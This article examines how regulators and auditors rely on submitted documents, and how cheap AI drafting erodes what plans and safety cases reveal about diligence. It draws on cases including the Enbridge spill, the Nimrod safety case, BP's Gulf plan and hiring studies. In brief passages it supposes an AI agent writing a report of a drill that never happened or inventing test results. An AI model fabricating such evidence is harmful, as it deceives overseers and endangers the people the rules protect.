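# AI-generated compliance paperwork and oversight that relies on documents

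## Why do regulators, funders and auditors rely on documents?

Documentation-based oversight means judging an organisation mainly by the documents it submits, with little direct observation of what it does. A safety regulator reads a factory's emergency plan. A research funder reads a grant application, and an auditor reads a company's records and writes a report for people who will never see them. In each case, the reader hopes the document reflects diligence, meaning real work such as testing, hazard analysis or checking records. Until recently, a good document took skilled people many hours to write, and readers could treat those hours as some evidence that the work had been done. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write such documents in minutes. How much this matters depends on what overseers were getting from the documents.

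### What an overseer cannot see

Overseers have too few people to watch everything. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan at least every five years. EPA's *Risk Management Program Requirements and Petitions to Modify the List of Regulated Substances* puts the number of these sites at about 11,510 in August 2024. In fiscal year 2025, EPA completed 472 compliance monitoring activities under its chemical-accident initiative, some of them under other laws. Even if each had been a visit to a different one of these sites, EPA would have reached about 4 per cent of them. Thirteen state and local agencies run the programme in their own areas and also make visits, but most plants have nobody from government on site on most days.

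The organisation also knows more than the overseer and may prefer to keep it that way. *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) notes that regulators need accurate information from an industry that does not want to disclose it and stands to suffer once they have it.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) saw the strongest case for making each firm analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them where firms differ a great deal and results are hard to measure. The two alternatives do badly in those conditions. Prescribing equipment or procedures works tolerably where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly. Setting a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaving the method to the firm works if the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost. Major accidents fit the conditions for requiring plans well, because a plant that has gone twenty years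 without an explosion may be careful or lucky, and a regulator can't tell which from its accident record.

Regulators who require firms to write plans can also inspect what the firms do. Coglianese and Lazer described US food inspectors who could review a meat plant's hazard plan and also take samples, and environmental inspectors who could arrive unannounced at a chemical site to see whether the firm was following its plan. Oversight comes to rely on documents when such visits are so rare that officials judge a firm mostly by its plan.

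### An emergency plan, from draft to approval

A hypothetical plant stores chlorine at the edge of a small town. The law requires an emergency plan, which the safety manager has to write. The plan must cover roughly what EPA (2020) lists for real American plants: emergency health care, staff training, and procedures for informing the public and the fire department. She also needs facts, such as how much chlorine the largest tank holds, who is on site at night, and how long the night crew would take to close the main valve. For the last of these she writes "ten minutes", a figure she could have found by timing the crew or simply guessed.

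The EPA estimates that a large manufacturer new to the agency's programme spends 33 hours preparing and submitting its plan, and another 188 hours documenting its accident-prevention programme. For a small or medium-sized site outside manufacturing, it estimates about 8 hours for the plan and 7 for the documentation.

The plan then goes to a reviewer, who checks it at a desk against a list of criteria. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority publishes such a list in its *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017). A report that meets the criteria is acceptable, and if it falls short the inspector decides whether to ask for more information or reject it. The reviewer finds a shutdown time, a named contractor and a telephone list. She can check that the required parts are present, that the figures agree with one another, and that the estimate of the worst release follows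 from the size of the tank. She might notice that ten minutes is quicker than other plants claim. But the sentence about the valve would read the same whether the manager timed the crew or guessed, so she cannot tell which from her desk. She also cannot tell whether the night shift has ever opened the plan. She approves it because it meets every criterion on the list.

In July 2010 an Enbridge pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and released more than 843,000 gallons of crude oil. Enbridge had stated in its emergency plan that it could detect a spill and shut down the line in 13 minutes. It took more than 17 hours, although control room instruments had indicated a leak almost immediately. A 2017 audit report from the U.S. Department of Transportation examined how the federal pipeline safety agency reviewed such plans as of 2013. Reviewers worked through 39 criteria, many of which nearly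 restated the regulations, and the agency could not refuse a plan that met the legal requirements. Six of the eleven plans in the auditors' sample assumed that detection and shutdown would take less than 20 minutes. An operator with no history of large spills could enter its own best estimate, and the regulations set no minimum.

Another operator in the sample had supplied a generic map that did not label the North Platte River, and had failed to identify a water intake and a state park close by and downstream. Its plan still passed, because the criterion required only that the operator list the relevant regional plans and certify that its own was consistent with them. Eleven plans is a small sample, and the agency has since added staff and cleared a large backlog. But the auditors' main point, which does not depend on the sample, is that review alone cannot fully establish whether anyone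 could carry out a plan. Drills can help establish this, but the agency had not led one since 2006.

A plan can also be right and make no difference. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, compared Enbridge's plan with what its crews did. According to the plan, responders should contain oil at its source first, and floating booms do not work in fast, shallow water. A reviewer who read this advice closely would have found it sound. But the first crew of four went a mile or more downstream and laid absorbent booms across a fast-flowing creek. A supervisor then concentrated most of the equipment almost nine miles from the rupture. The investigators thought underflow dams, which hold back floating oil while water passes beneath, would have worked better, but the company's response stock held no materials for them.

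For chemical sites, EPA's *Risk Management Program Emergency Response Exercises* (2026) describes required drills that go beyond the written plan. All but the lowest-risk sites must test their emergency contact list every year, and those that respond to releases with their own staff must hold a tabletop exercise at least every three years. They must also hold field exercises, but there is no minimum frequency. (EPA has proposed changes to the wider rule and took comments on them until May 2026.) Each site writes up its own exercises, so an official who did not attend still relies on a document to learn about them.

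### The main kinds of document

An application is a request for something the overseer can grant or refuse, such as research money, a licence or a contract, and includes the applicant's reasons for deserving it. A regulatory filing, such as the chlorine plan, is a document that someone sends to a regulator because a rule requires it or a procedure invites it.

A safety case is more demanding than a plan. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The manager of the chlorine plant would have to argue that closing the valve in ten minutes is fast enough to protect the town, and attach the timings that support the figure. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to disasters including the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 Flixborough factory explosion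 and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. Industries including rail, aviation, medicine and defence now use safety cases too.

An audit report gives an outside examiner's findings on whether an organisation's accounts, records or practices meet some standard. Its readers rely on the diligence of both the organisation and the auditor, who may have worked largely from documents. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, and the signer is answerable for it. It can be a single sentence at the end of any of the other documents.

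### Five jobs a document does

People who defend paperwork and people who complain about it often have different uses of it in mind. This section distinguishes five uses, because not all of them depend on the document taking effort to write.

When a document takes three weeks to prepare, fewer people submit one. This keeps the pile small enough to read and discourages people who are not serious. The document works as a filter only because preparing it is a burden, and almost any other burden, such as a fee or a long queue, would also work. The filter has little effect on the chlorine plant, which must file its plan regardless, but it can have a large effect in a grant competition or a complaints office, where anyone may submit.

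A document can also show quality by acting as a costly signal, an action that takes less effort for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. A manager who has timed her crew and walked the length of her pipes can write a detailed plan fairly quickly because she already has the details. A manager who has done neither must do that work first or invent consistent details. The reviewer relies on this difference in effort, which is largely what the formal theory of signals is about. If both managers can get a detailed plan without effort, the reviewer can no longer use the detail to tell them apart.

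Documents also record facts that somebody can check later. "Ten minutes" is weak evidence when a reviewer reads it, but it becomes useful when an inspector can time it. EPA also uses filed plans to choose which sites to inspect. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly ranks chemical sites on information about their substances, activities and location to decide which to visit each year. Documents can serve these purposes without being expensive, but their entries must be specific and somebody must check some of them, since a false entry can send the inspector to the wrong plant.

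Documents also commit the people who sign them. In Massachusetts, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must plan how to use less, and Coglianese and Lazer noted that a planner authorised by the state had to certify each plan. A signature has force because of what happens to the signer if the statement proves false, so easier drafting leaves that force mostly intact. It may weaken it indirectly, because a manager who receives a finished plan may not know what she is signing as she would after spending a month on it.

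The last job of a required document is to make its author think the problem through, and this job is the hardest to classify. Coglianese and Lazer argued that a planning requirement can force firms to confront risks they would not otherwise have thought worth studying. The Massachusetts law relied heavily on this effect, since firms had to write the plans but did not have to carry them out, and the public could not read them. The benefit comes from the analysis, however much or little effort the writing takes. Still, as long as it was hard to produce a passable text without doing some of the analysis, requiring the text in effect meant requiring the analysis. This was never very reliable. Paper safety, meaning safety documents that people produce to satisfy a requirement without doing the analysis they are supposed to record, is older than AI. AI drafting makes the requirement less reliable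 still, though a manager who wants to do the thinking can still do it and leave only the writing to a machine.

### What AI makes cheaper

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text, first to predict the next words and then to follow instructions. It will write a fluent emergency plan for a chlorine plant if asked. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that can also use tools. It can search files, run software, fill in forms, look at the results and continue for many steps with little human help.

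AI most obviously saves time in drafting. The computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, collected evidence up to August 2026 on 50 kinds of communication that AI lets people produce with almost no effort, including grant proposals, comments on proposed regulations, patent applications and insurance claims. In one entry, a California security firm cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. The collection gathers cases in which the effort fell sharply, so it cannot show how often institutions coped, and Narayanan marks many of its figures as unverified. It mostly covers how effort used to filter submissions, and has no separate entries for safety cases, audit reports or attestations. A quickly produced draft can also look finished when it is not. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Stanford and the coaching company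 BetterUp had coined "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but has too little substance to move a task forward.

Tailoring a text to its reader's criteria used to take time because the writer had to study the reader. Narayanan considers a study of 5 million cover letters on the freelance job site Freelancer.com the best evidence in the collection. After AI writing tools arrived, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 51 per cent, and employers gave more weight to applicants' work history. Regulatory documents may be easier to tailor than cover letters because regulators often publish their criteria. A language model given the 39 pipeline criteria and a description of a pipeline can write a paragraph addressing each criterion.

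Agents matter most for assembling supporting evidence. The manager of the chlorine plant might once have spent days searching maintenance logs, training records and old test results for the pages that support each claim in her plan. An agent with access to the files can do much of that search, and where the records exist, it may find more than she would have found alone. If there is no record of anyone timing the night crew, she can hold a drill, submit the plan with the gap visible, or have the agent write a report of a drill that never took place.

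## What happens when a document that was costly to write becomes cheap?

Michael Spence's 1973 economic model of documents that take effort to produce explains how employers learn about workers whose ability they cannot observe. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) describe its central idea, that every worker could improve her chances by making more effort, but only the more able find it worthwhile, because effort is easier for them. An example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning fails for a regulator reading safety reports.

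### A worked example

Suppose a regulator approves every firm that files a good safety report, and approval is worth 50 to a firm, in arbitrary units. Some firms are diligent and some are careless, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. A good report costs a careless firm 60 but a diligent firm only 20, because the diligent firm already has the details.

A diligent firm gains 30 by filing, while a careless firm would lose 10 and so does not file. The regulator can therefore be certain from the decision to file that a firm is diligent, even if it cannot check any statement in the report.

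Now suppose AI cuts both costs to a tenth, so that a good report costs a diligent firm 2 and a careless firm 6. The diligent firm gains 48 by filing and the careless firm gains 44, so both file. If 30 firms in every 100 are diligent, the regulator receives 100 reports instead of 30. A firm that files now has a 30 per cent chance of being diligent, the same as any other firm, so filing no longer helps the regulator tell diligent firms from careless ones.

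The careless firm still pays three times as much as the diligent one, but this no longer helps the regulator, because the careless firm is deterred only if its cost exceeds the reward of 50.

| Case | Cost to a diligent firm | Cost to a careless firm | Who files | Chance that a filer is diligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 60 | Diligent firms only | 100% |
| AI cuts both costs by a tenth | 18 | 54 | Diligent firms only | 100% |
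| AI halves both costs | 10 | 30 | Both | 30% |
| AI cuts both costs to a tenth | 2 | 6 | Both | 30% |
| AI does the writing, but the report must contain results that only real tests produce | 2 | 58 | Diligent firms only | 100% |

In the example, cheaper writing does no harm until the careless firm's cost drops below 50. At that point all careless firms start filing, and a report no longer distinguishes them from diligent ones. Real careless firms differ in their costs, so the change would be more gradual. If a tenth of careless firms file, a firm that files a report still has an 81 per cent chance of being diligent. If half of them file, the chance is 46 per cent.

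In the last row, the diligent firm has already run the tests as part of its ordinary work. The careless firm has not, and would have to spend 52 on them on top of 6 for the writing. If the tests cost only 30, the careless firm would file, but it would have to run the tests first, which is what the regulator wanted. So the requirement works in either case, as long as nobody can produce the results without testing. If an AI agent invents a convincing table of results, the careless firm's cost falls back to 6.

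Suppose approving a careless firm does as much harm as approving a diligent one does good. The regulator should then approve a firm only if the chance that it is diligent is above one half. Once both kinds of firm file reports, that chance is only 30 per cent, so the regulator should stop approving firms on their reports alone. Diligent firms then lose an approval that used to leave them 30 better off, although their reports are as good as before. If the regulator doesn't notice that careless firms are now filing too, 70 of every 100 firms it approves will be careless.

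### Burdens that sort people, and burdens that sort them badly

In Spence's model, people differ in how hard the signal is for them to produce. A burden that is equal for everyone can also sort people if they differ in how much they stand to gain. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, worked this out for welfare programmes, where a government wants to help the people in greatest need but cannot observe need directly. In their example, one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If qualifying takes 11 units of well-being from each of them, the second does not apply. Nichols and Zeckhauser called such a burden an "ordeal" and suggested that tedious administrative procedures may serve this purpose.

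The ordeal is pure waste. Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted it because sorting applicants leaves more money for those who need it most, but some of their other screening methods waste less. Suppose a programme gives $5,000 in cash to people who report an income of $1,000, and some recipients are hiding another $9,000. The programme could instead give $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of basic housing. The genuinely poor would have spent $2,000 on such housing anyway, so they lose nothing. The impostors live in better housing, so they value the basic kind at less than $2,000. A regulator does something similar when it asks for records that a diligent firm keeps anyway.

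Such restrictions work only if they burden impostors much more than the intended recipients, and sometimes they don't. Nichols and Zeckhauser discussed a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to live at home. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, would cover her only if she stayed in hospital, until President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the rule might still be efficient on average, since most very ill people would rather be in hospital.

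*Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, a field experiment on cash transfers in Indonesia, tested how well burdens sort applicants. Requiring people to apply could lead them to select themselves, but moving the application site further away deterred rich and poor about equally. According to the researchers' model, waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to detectably improve who applied. A slightly heavier burden mostly made applying harder.

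The effect of AI on a paperwork filter depends on whom the filter was keeping out. Suppose a complaints office has a form that takes most people 11 units of effort to complete, and people complain only when the complaint is worth more to them than the effort. One person has a complaint worth 100 to her and another has one worth 10, so only the first complains. A third person also has a complaint worth 100, but she reads the office's language badly and would need 120 units of effort to complete the form. If AI reduces the effort to 5 for everyone, all three complain. The office gains a trivial complaint and a serious one that it should already have been receiving. Whether it is better off depends on how many people of each kind there are and whether its staff can still read everything.

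### Honest reports that stop informing

A document can lose its value even if the sender is diligent and truthful. US banks must report transactions they consider suspicious, and the law leaves "suspicious" vague so that money launderers cannot work around a fixed rule. Authorities fine banks for missing a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank responds. The bank pays to check a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering, and decides whether to report it. Investigators see only whether a report exists, because a short form cannot convey how suspicious the bank was.

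Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 transactions involve money laundering, and the bank's check is right nine times in ten. It flags 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 innocent ones. If the bank reports only what it flags, investigators receive 180 reports, half of which concern laundering. If it reports all 1,000 transactions, the share falls to 10 per cent, and the reports do not help investigators choose where to look.

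The bank decides by comparing the cost of filing with the fine it risks. Suppose filing costs $100, checking a transaction costs another $100, and investigators uncover one in ten unreported laundering transactions. (Takáts let the government choose how hard to investigate, but a fixed rate simplifies the arithmetic.) About 1.2 per cent of unflagged transactions are laundering, so each one carries roughly a 0.12 per cent risk of a fine. If the fine is above $82,000, the bank protects itself by reporting everything. If it is below about $13,000, the bank saves money by not checking at all. A fine between those amounts produces selective, useful reports.

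If AI cuts the cost of filing to $10 while checking still costs $100, the bank won't check unless the fine is at least about $11,000. But any fine above $8,200 makes a bank that checks report everything, so no fine produces selective reports any more. If AI also makes checking ten times cheaper, fines from about $1,300 to $8,200 produce selective reports again, but the authorities would have to reduce their fines to that range. Takáts proved the general result that reporting must cost enough relative to monitoring, and warned in 2006 that new technology would probably lower reporting costs and could cause this problem.

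The American figures Takáts collected fit the model loosely. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the attacks of September 2001 changed financial policing in many other ways, and the number of prosecutions is a rough measure of how informative the reports were.

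Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. So pressure on banks can produce useful information as well as defensive paperwork, at least when filing a report still takes some work.

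### What happened to job applications

The best measurements of a document losing its value come from hiring, where researchers can see the text, some of the effort behind it and how the reader responded. In Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026), the Wharton economist Kessler called AI-written applications "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that take the sender almost no effort or money. Two of the hiring studies use Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers send a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a tailored proposal in one click, and employers cannot see who used it.

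Galdin and Silbert examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score each proposal on, for example, whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better (roughly a typical difference between proposals) helped a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $26. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth $15. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for workers whose proposals showed engagement with the particular job, while polished but generic writing had no detectable value to them, which supports the idea that they were looking for effort.

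Employers had good reason to look for better proposals, because the workers they hired who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, largely because those workers had spent longer on the application. Galdin and Silbert found no such link in the later period, though they had only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before. Time spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposal. Among workers who used the site's tool, those who spent longer had lower-scoring proposals.

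Before ChatGPT, workers took an average of a minute and a half from opening the job post to applying. Even this small effort carried information, probably because the expected reward was also small, with about 29 applicants competing for each job. By the later period, the average had risen to 63 applicants per job, although AI may not explain all of the increase.

These results are observations from a real market, but Galdin and Silbert's most quoted figures come from a simulation. They estimated a model of the market using data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals, so that employers had to choose on price, reputation and a few other visible facts. Without proposals, employers in the model hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fall by 5 per cent, and the total gain to workers and employers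 falls by 1 per cent. Able workers lose partly because they tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they do badly when employers compare workers mainly on price.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loss from weaker signals in the actual market, where a better proposal was still worth $15 and employers could look for other evidence. The share of hired workers who completed their jobs also fell only slightly in the later period, to 99 per cent of its earlier level. This does not refute the simulation, since AI may have made weaker workers better at coding while making their proposals less informative. But nobody has directly observed the predicted shift towards less able workers. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggested that an employer could hire someone for the first 10 per cent of a job before offering the rest. Like real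 test results in a safety report, this trial would provide evidence that good writing cannot.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the same site around the launch of the writing tool, using 2023 applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how well the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. In their November 2026 version, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52 per cent after the launch, which updates the 51 per cent in Narayanan's collection. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared, and the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 per cent stronger.

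Workers used the tool for only about 17 per cent of letters, but employers also gave less weight to tailoring in the others. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it, though some of those may have come from ChatGPT or similar products. Even so, the result roughly fits the worked example. If readers cannot tell the two kinds of letter apart, they trust both less, and people who did the work themselves lose some of the benefit. The decline began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the site before.

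Tailoring had never given employers much information, so the fall of half was small in absolute terms. It accounted for less than 0.03 per cent of the variation in callbacks before the tool arrived and about 0.01 per cent afterwards. Cui and colleagues also found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, although they regard this as preliminary. Because both studies use data from the same site, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between studies of two separate markets would be.

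In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and two colleagues at Tilburg University report two field experiments on ordinary graduate jobs. In the first, they gave 137 students an hour to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and let some of them use ChatGPT 3.5. Recruiters from those companies graded the letters without knowing about the experiment. The letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, though the statistical evidence for this effect is weak. The weakest letters gained most. The students with ChatGPT were not detectably more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT had mainly improved openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. Since the students used a model from 2022, the result on motivation may not hold for current models.

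In the second experiment, the Tilburg team asked 401 recruiters to grade letters from the first. Recruiters who were told only that some applicants had used ChatGPT picked out the right letters 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Only the recruiters who were told exactly which letters involved ChatGPT rewarded good human writing. They gave higher grades to the best letters written without it and were more willing to interview the applicants who wrote them, but they did not mark down the letters that involved ChatGPT.

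The team then used a model to estimate the loss to the job market when firms match with the wrong applicants, and put it at up to 0.8 per cent. Like Galdin and Silbert's 1 per cent, this figure is calculated from assumptions about how firms and workers behave. Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026), in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Dutch for "AI makes applying easier but matching harder"), give a later estimate of about 1 per cent. They also expect firms to rely more on interviews and tests, which take more staff time, so some of the work that applicants save would shift to the people who judge them.

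### How far hiring resembles regulation

A firm that files invented test results may face a fine or a prosecution, whereas a freelancer who overstates her enthusiasm for a job risks very little. The risk of a penalty can replace the cost of writing that AI has removed. In the worked example, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 450 would be enough to keep a careless firm from filing, even if the report cost only 6 to write. But a penalty for false statements deters only statements definite enough to be false. An inspector could not disprove a firm's promise to respond promptly to any leak. The pipeline operators who entered their own best estimates of shutdown times were not obviously lying either, even when the estimates were hopeless.

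Employers on Freelancer.com were also free to ignore proposals they no longer trusted, and they began doing so within a month. Many regulators have less freedom. The US pipeline agency could not refuse an emergency plan that met the legal requirements, whatever its reviewers thought of it. Regulators also learn more slowly, because a chemical plant with a worthless plan can run for twenty years without an accident, whereas someone who hires a freelancer usually finds out within days whether the work is good. So the likelier danger in regulation is that officials keep trusting documents after the reason for trusting them has gone.

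In another respect, the job market is closer to regulation than the worked example is. A careless firm in the example can choose not to file, but the chlorine plant has to file its plan whether or not anyone has timed the night crew. If every firm must file, the regulator learns nothing from the existence of a report and has to look for diligence in its quality and detail. Every bidder on Freelancer.com likewise sent employers a proposal, and when the detail in those proposals became much less useful, employers turned to workers' past records. A regulator can similarly use inspection results and accident histories, although a new firm has neither, just as a new freelancer has no reviews.

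The size of the loss also depends on the careless firm's original cost of 60, which the worked example assumed. If such a firm could always get a passable report for 15, by copying another plant's plan or paying a consultant, it would have been filing long before AI arrived, and the reports the regulator received would have been no better as evidence of diligence than they are now.

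## Did paperwork show real diligence before AI?

Two disasters from before language models suggest that careless organisations could sometimes get a passable report for much less money than the worked example assumed, or that they spent the money on something other than analysis. In one, a safety case took years to write and still described equipment that did not exist. In the other, an oil company filed an emergency plan worded much like its competitors' plans. But there is evidence that laws requiring factories to write plans reduced pollution.

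### How the Nimrod safety case came about

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes on the government's behalf and reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The danger had built up over two decades. In about 1969 the manufacturer ran a duct for hot engine air through a bay beside a fuel tank. In about 1979 it added an air-conditioning system that used the duct, and in about 1989 it fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. JPT's *A "Normal" Accident* explains that fuel overflowing from a full tank fell on the tarmac when the aircraft was on the ground, but in flight it blew along the side of the aircraft and some came back in through gaps in the panels. Fuel could then collect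 in a bay that also contained exposed metal at about 400 degrees.

A safety case was the best chance to notice this. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the Review's executive summary, which describes how the safety case was produced between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

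When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. The Review found that BAE deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer. The gaps were still visible in BAE's reports, but the ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

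The ministry's team then had to rate the hazards that BAE had left open, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. The safety case was complete by 2005, but none of the three organisations had properly assessed the fire hazard.

### What it got wrong

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the main errors in the safety case. According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the bay, but the bay had neither. It also described the duct as hot only while the engines were starting, although crews used it throughout the flight for air conditioning. It gave the rate of leaks from a fuel coupling, a joint between two pipes, as one in a million flying hours.

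The last figure was far too low. The aircraft had more than 400 couplings, and even if the estimate applied to each one, it would imply about 0.4 leaks per thousand flying hours across the whole aircraft. JPT gives the actual rate of fuel-system leaks as 0.5 per thousand hours in 1980 and 3.5 in 2000. Some of those leaks may have come from other parts, but anyone who compared the estimate with the maintenance records would have had reason to question it.

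People who flew or serviced the aircraft could have corrected the error about the duct from memory. But very few staff at the fleet's base, RAF Kinloss, knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

The Review's main explanation was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and thought they were writing down something they already knew. In November 2004, the hot duct on another Nimrod ruptured. This should have alerted the team to the danger, according to the Review, but they completed the safety case with the fire risk still rated tolerable.

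Haddon-Cave called the wider problem a culture of "paper safety" and listed twelve common faults in military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long documents about it, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked how people had produced a safety case but paid little attention to whether it was right. He pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints. One witness, a former railway inspector, said auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

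The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash, but this is a counterfactual judgement. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and BAE maintained that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The safety case clearly contained errors, whatever started the fire. BAE accepted that it had made mistakes in the safety work and apologised for them in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

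It is harder to say how common such documents were. Investigators examined this one closely because an aircraft had crashed, and they had no such reason to study the safety cases of aircraft that kept flying. Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house and give front-line crews and mechanics a major role.

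### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 people and caused one of the largest oil spills in history. BP had a 582-page regional spill plan. The Associated Press found glaring errors in it, which CBS News reported in *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate*. A professor it named as a wildlife expert had died four years before BP filed it. Its list of sensitive local wildlife included walruses and sea otters, which do not live anywhere near the Gulf.

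BP's competitors had made the same mistakes. Mufson and Eilperin (2010) reported in the Washington Post that five oil companies had filed plans of more than 500 pages each with the same reassuring language, and four of the five mentioned walruses. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency responsible, approved every one. According to a National Geographic article quoted by UNB Libraries, the walruses appeared because the companies had copied text from older plans for the Arctic.

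These mistakes suggest that nobody had read the plans closely, but they did not make the spill any worse. A more important problem was BP's claim that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, several times the rate at which the well eventually leaked. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the staff of the national commission on the spill, who found that BP also had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which is slow. Correcting the wildlife list and finding a living expert would not have filled that gap in the plan.

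### Three explanations of empty documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), published before BP wrote its plan, the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents", meaning that they have no real chance of working but reassure people that someone is in control. The idea came from research in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. In University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke describes an oil industry plan there under which skimming vessels would collect 1,000 of 4,000 spilled barrels and crews would recover another 1,500 from the shore, more than 60 per cent in total. Clarke would have counted 20 per cent as a success, and knew of no spill on open water where responders had achieved even that.

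According to Clarke, the planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where clean-up can work, and applied them to large spills at sea. Clarke suspected that BP had also extended shallow-water methods to deep water, but did not yet have the evidence. The commission staff's finding is consistent with that suspicion, but does not show how BP's planners reasoned.

Clarke thought that companies and regulators both wanted such plans because neither could admit in public that they couldn't handle a large spill. Clarke told Grist (2010) that a man came up after a conference talk and said quietly, "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it." If Clarke is right, the emptiest plans should be for rare, very large accidents that nobody knows how to control. Clarke also said that the chemical industry generally plans well and that airlines are excellent at it,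 so the theory doesn't imply that all planning is empty. It also doesn't fit the Nimrod very well, because engineers could have dealt with the fire hazard once they recognised it, so nobody needed to pretend.

Power's explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997) fits the Nimrod better. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to areas such as hospitals, teaching and the environment. Auditors cannot easily judge surgery or teaching directly, so they check the organisation's own controls, for example whether it has a procedure and keeps records of following it. Power predicts that organisations will then put effort into being easy to audit. Their records may gradually stop matching the work, or the work may change to suit the records, and a scandal will usually lead to more auditing of the same kind. The Nimrod had a safety management plan, an independent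 adviser and a formal sign-off, so an auditor who checked only that these existed would have been satisfied.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but did not define it precisely. In *Working Law* (2016) and earlier research, Edelman argued that employers adopted visible signs of compliance, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these between firms. Over time, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, though some of the offices and procedures did help employees. Under this theory, where a law is vague, firms' documents will become similar and overseers will come to accept documents in the usual form as compliance.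 The five oil companies' plans seem to fit this pattern, although copying to save money would produce the same result.

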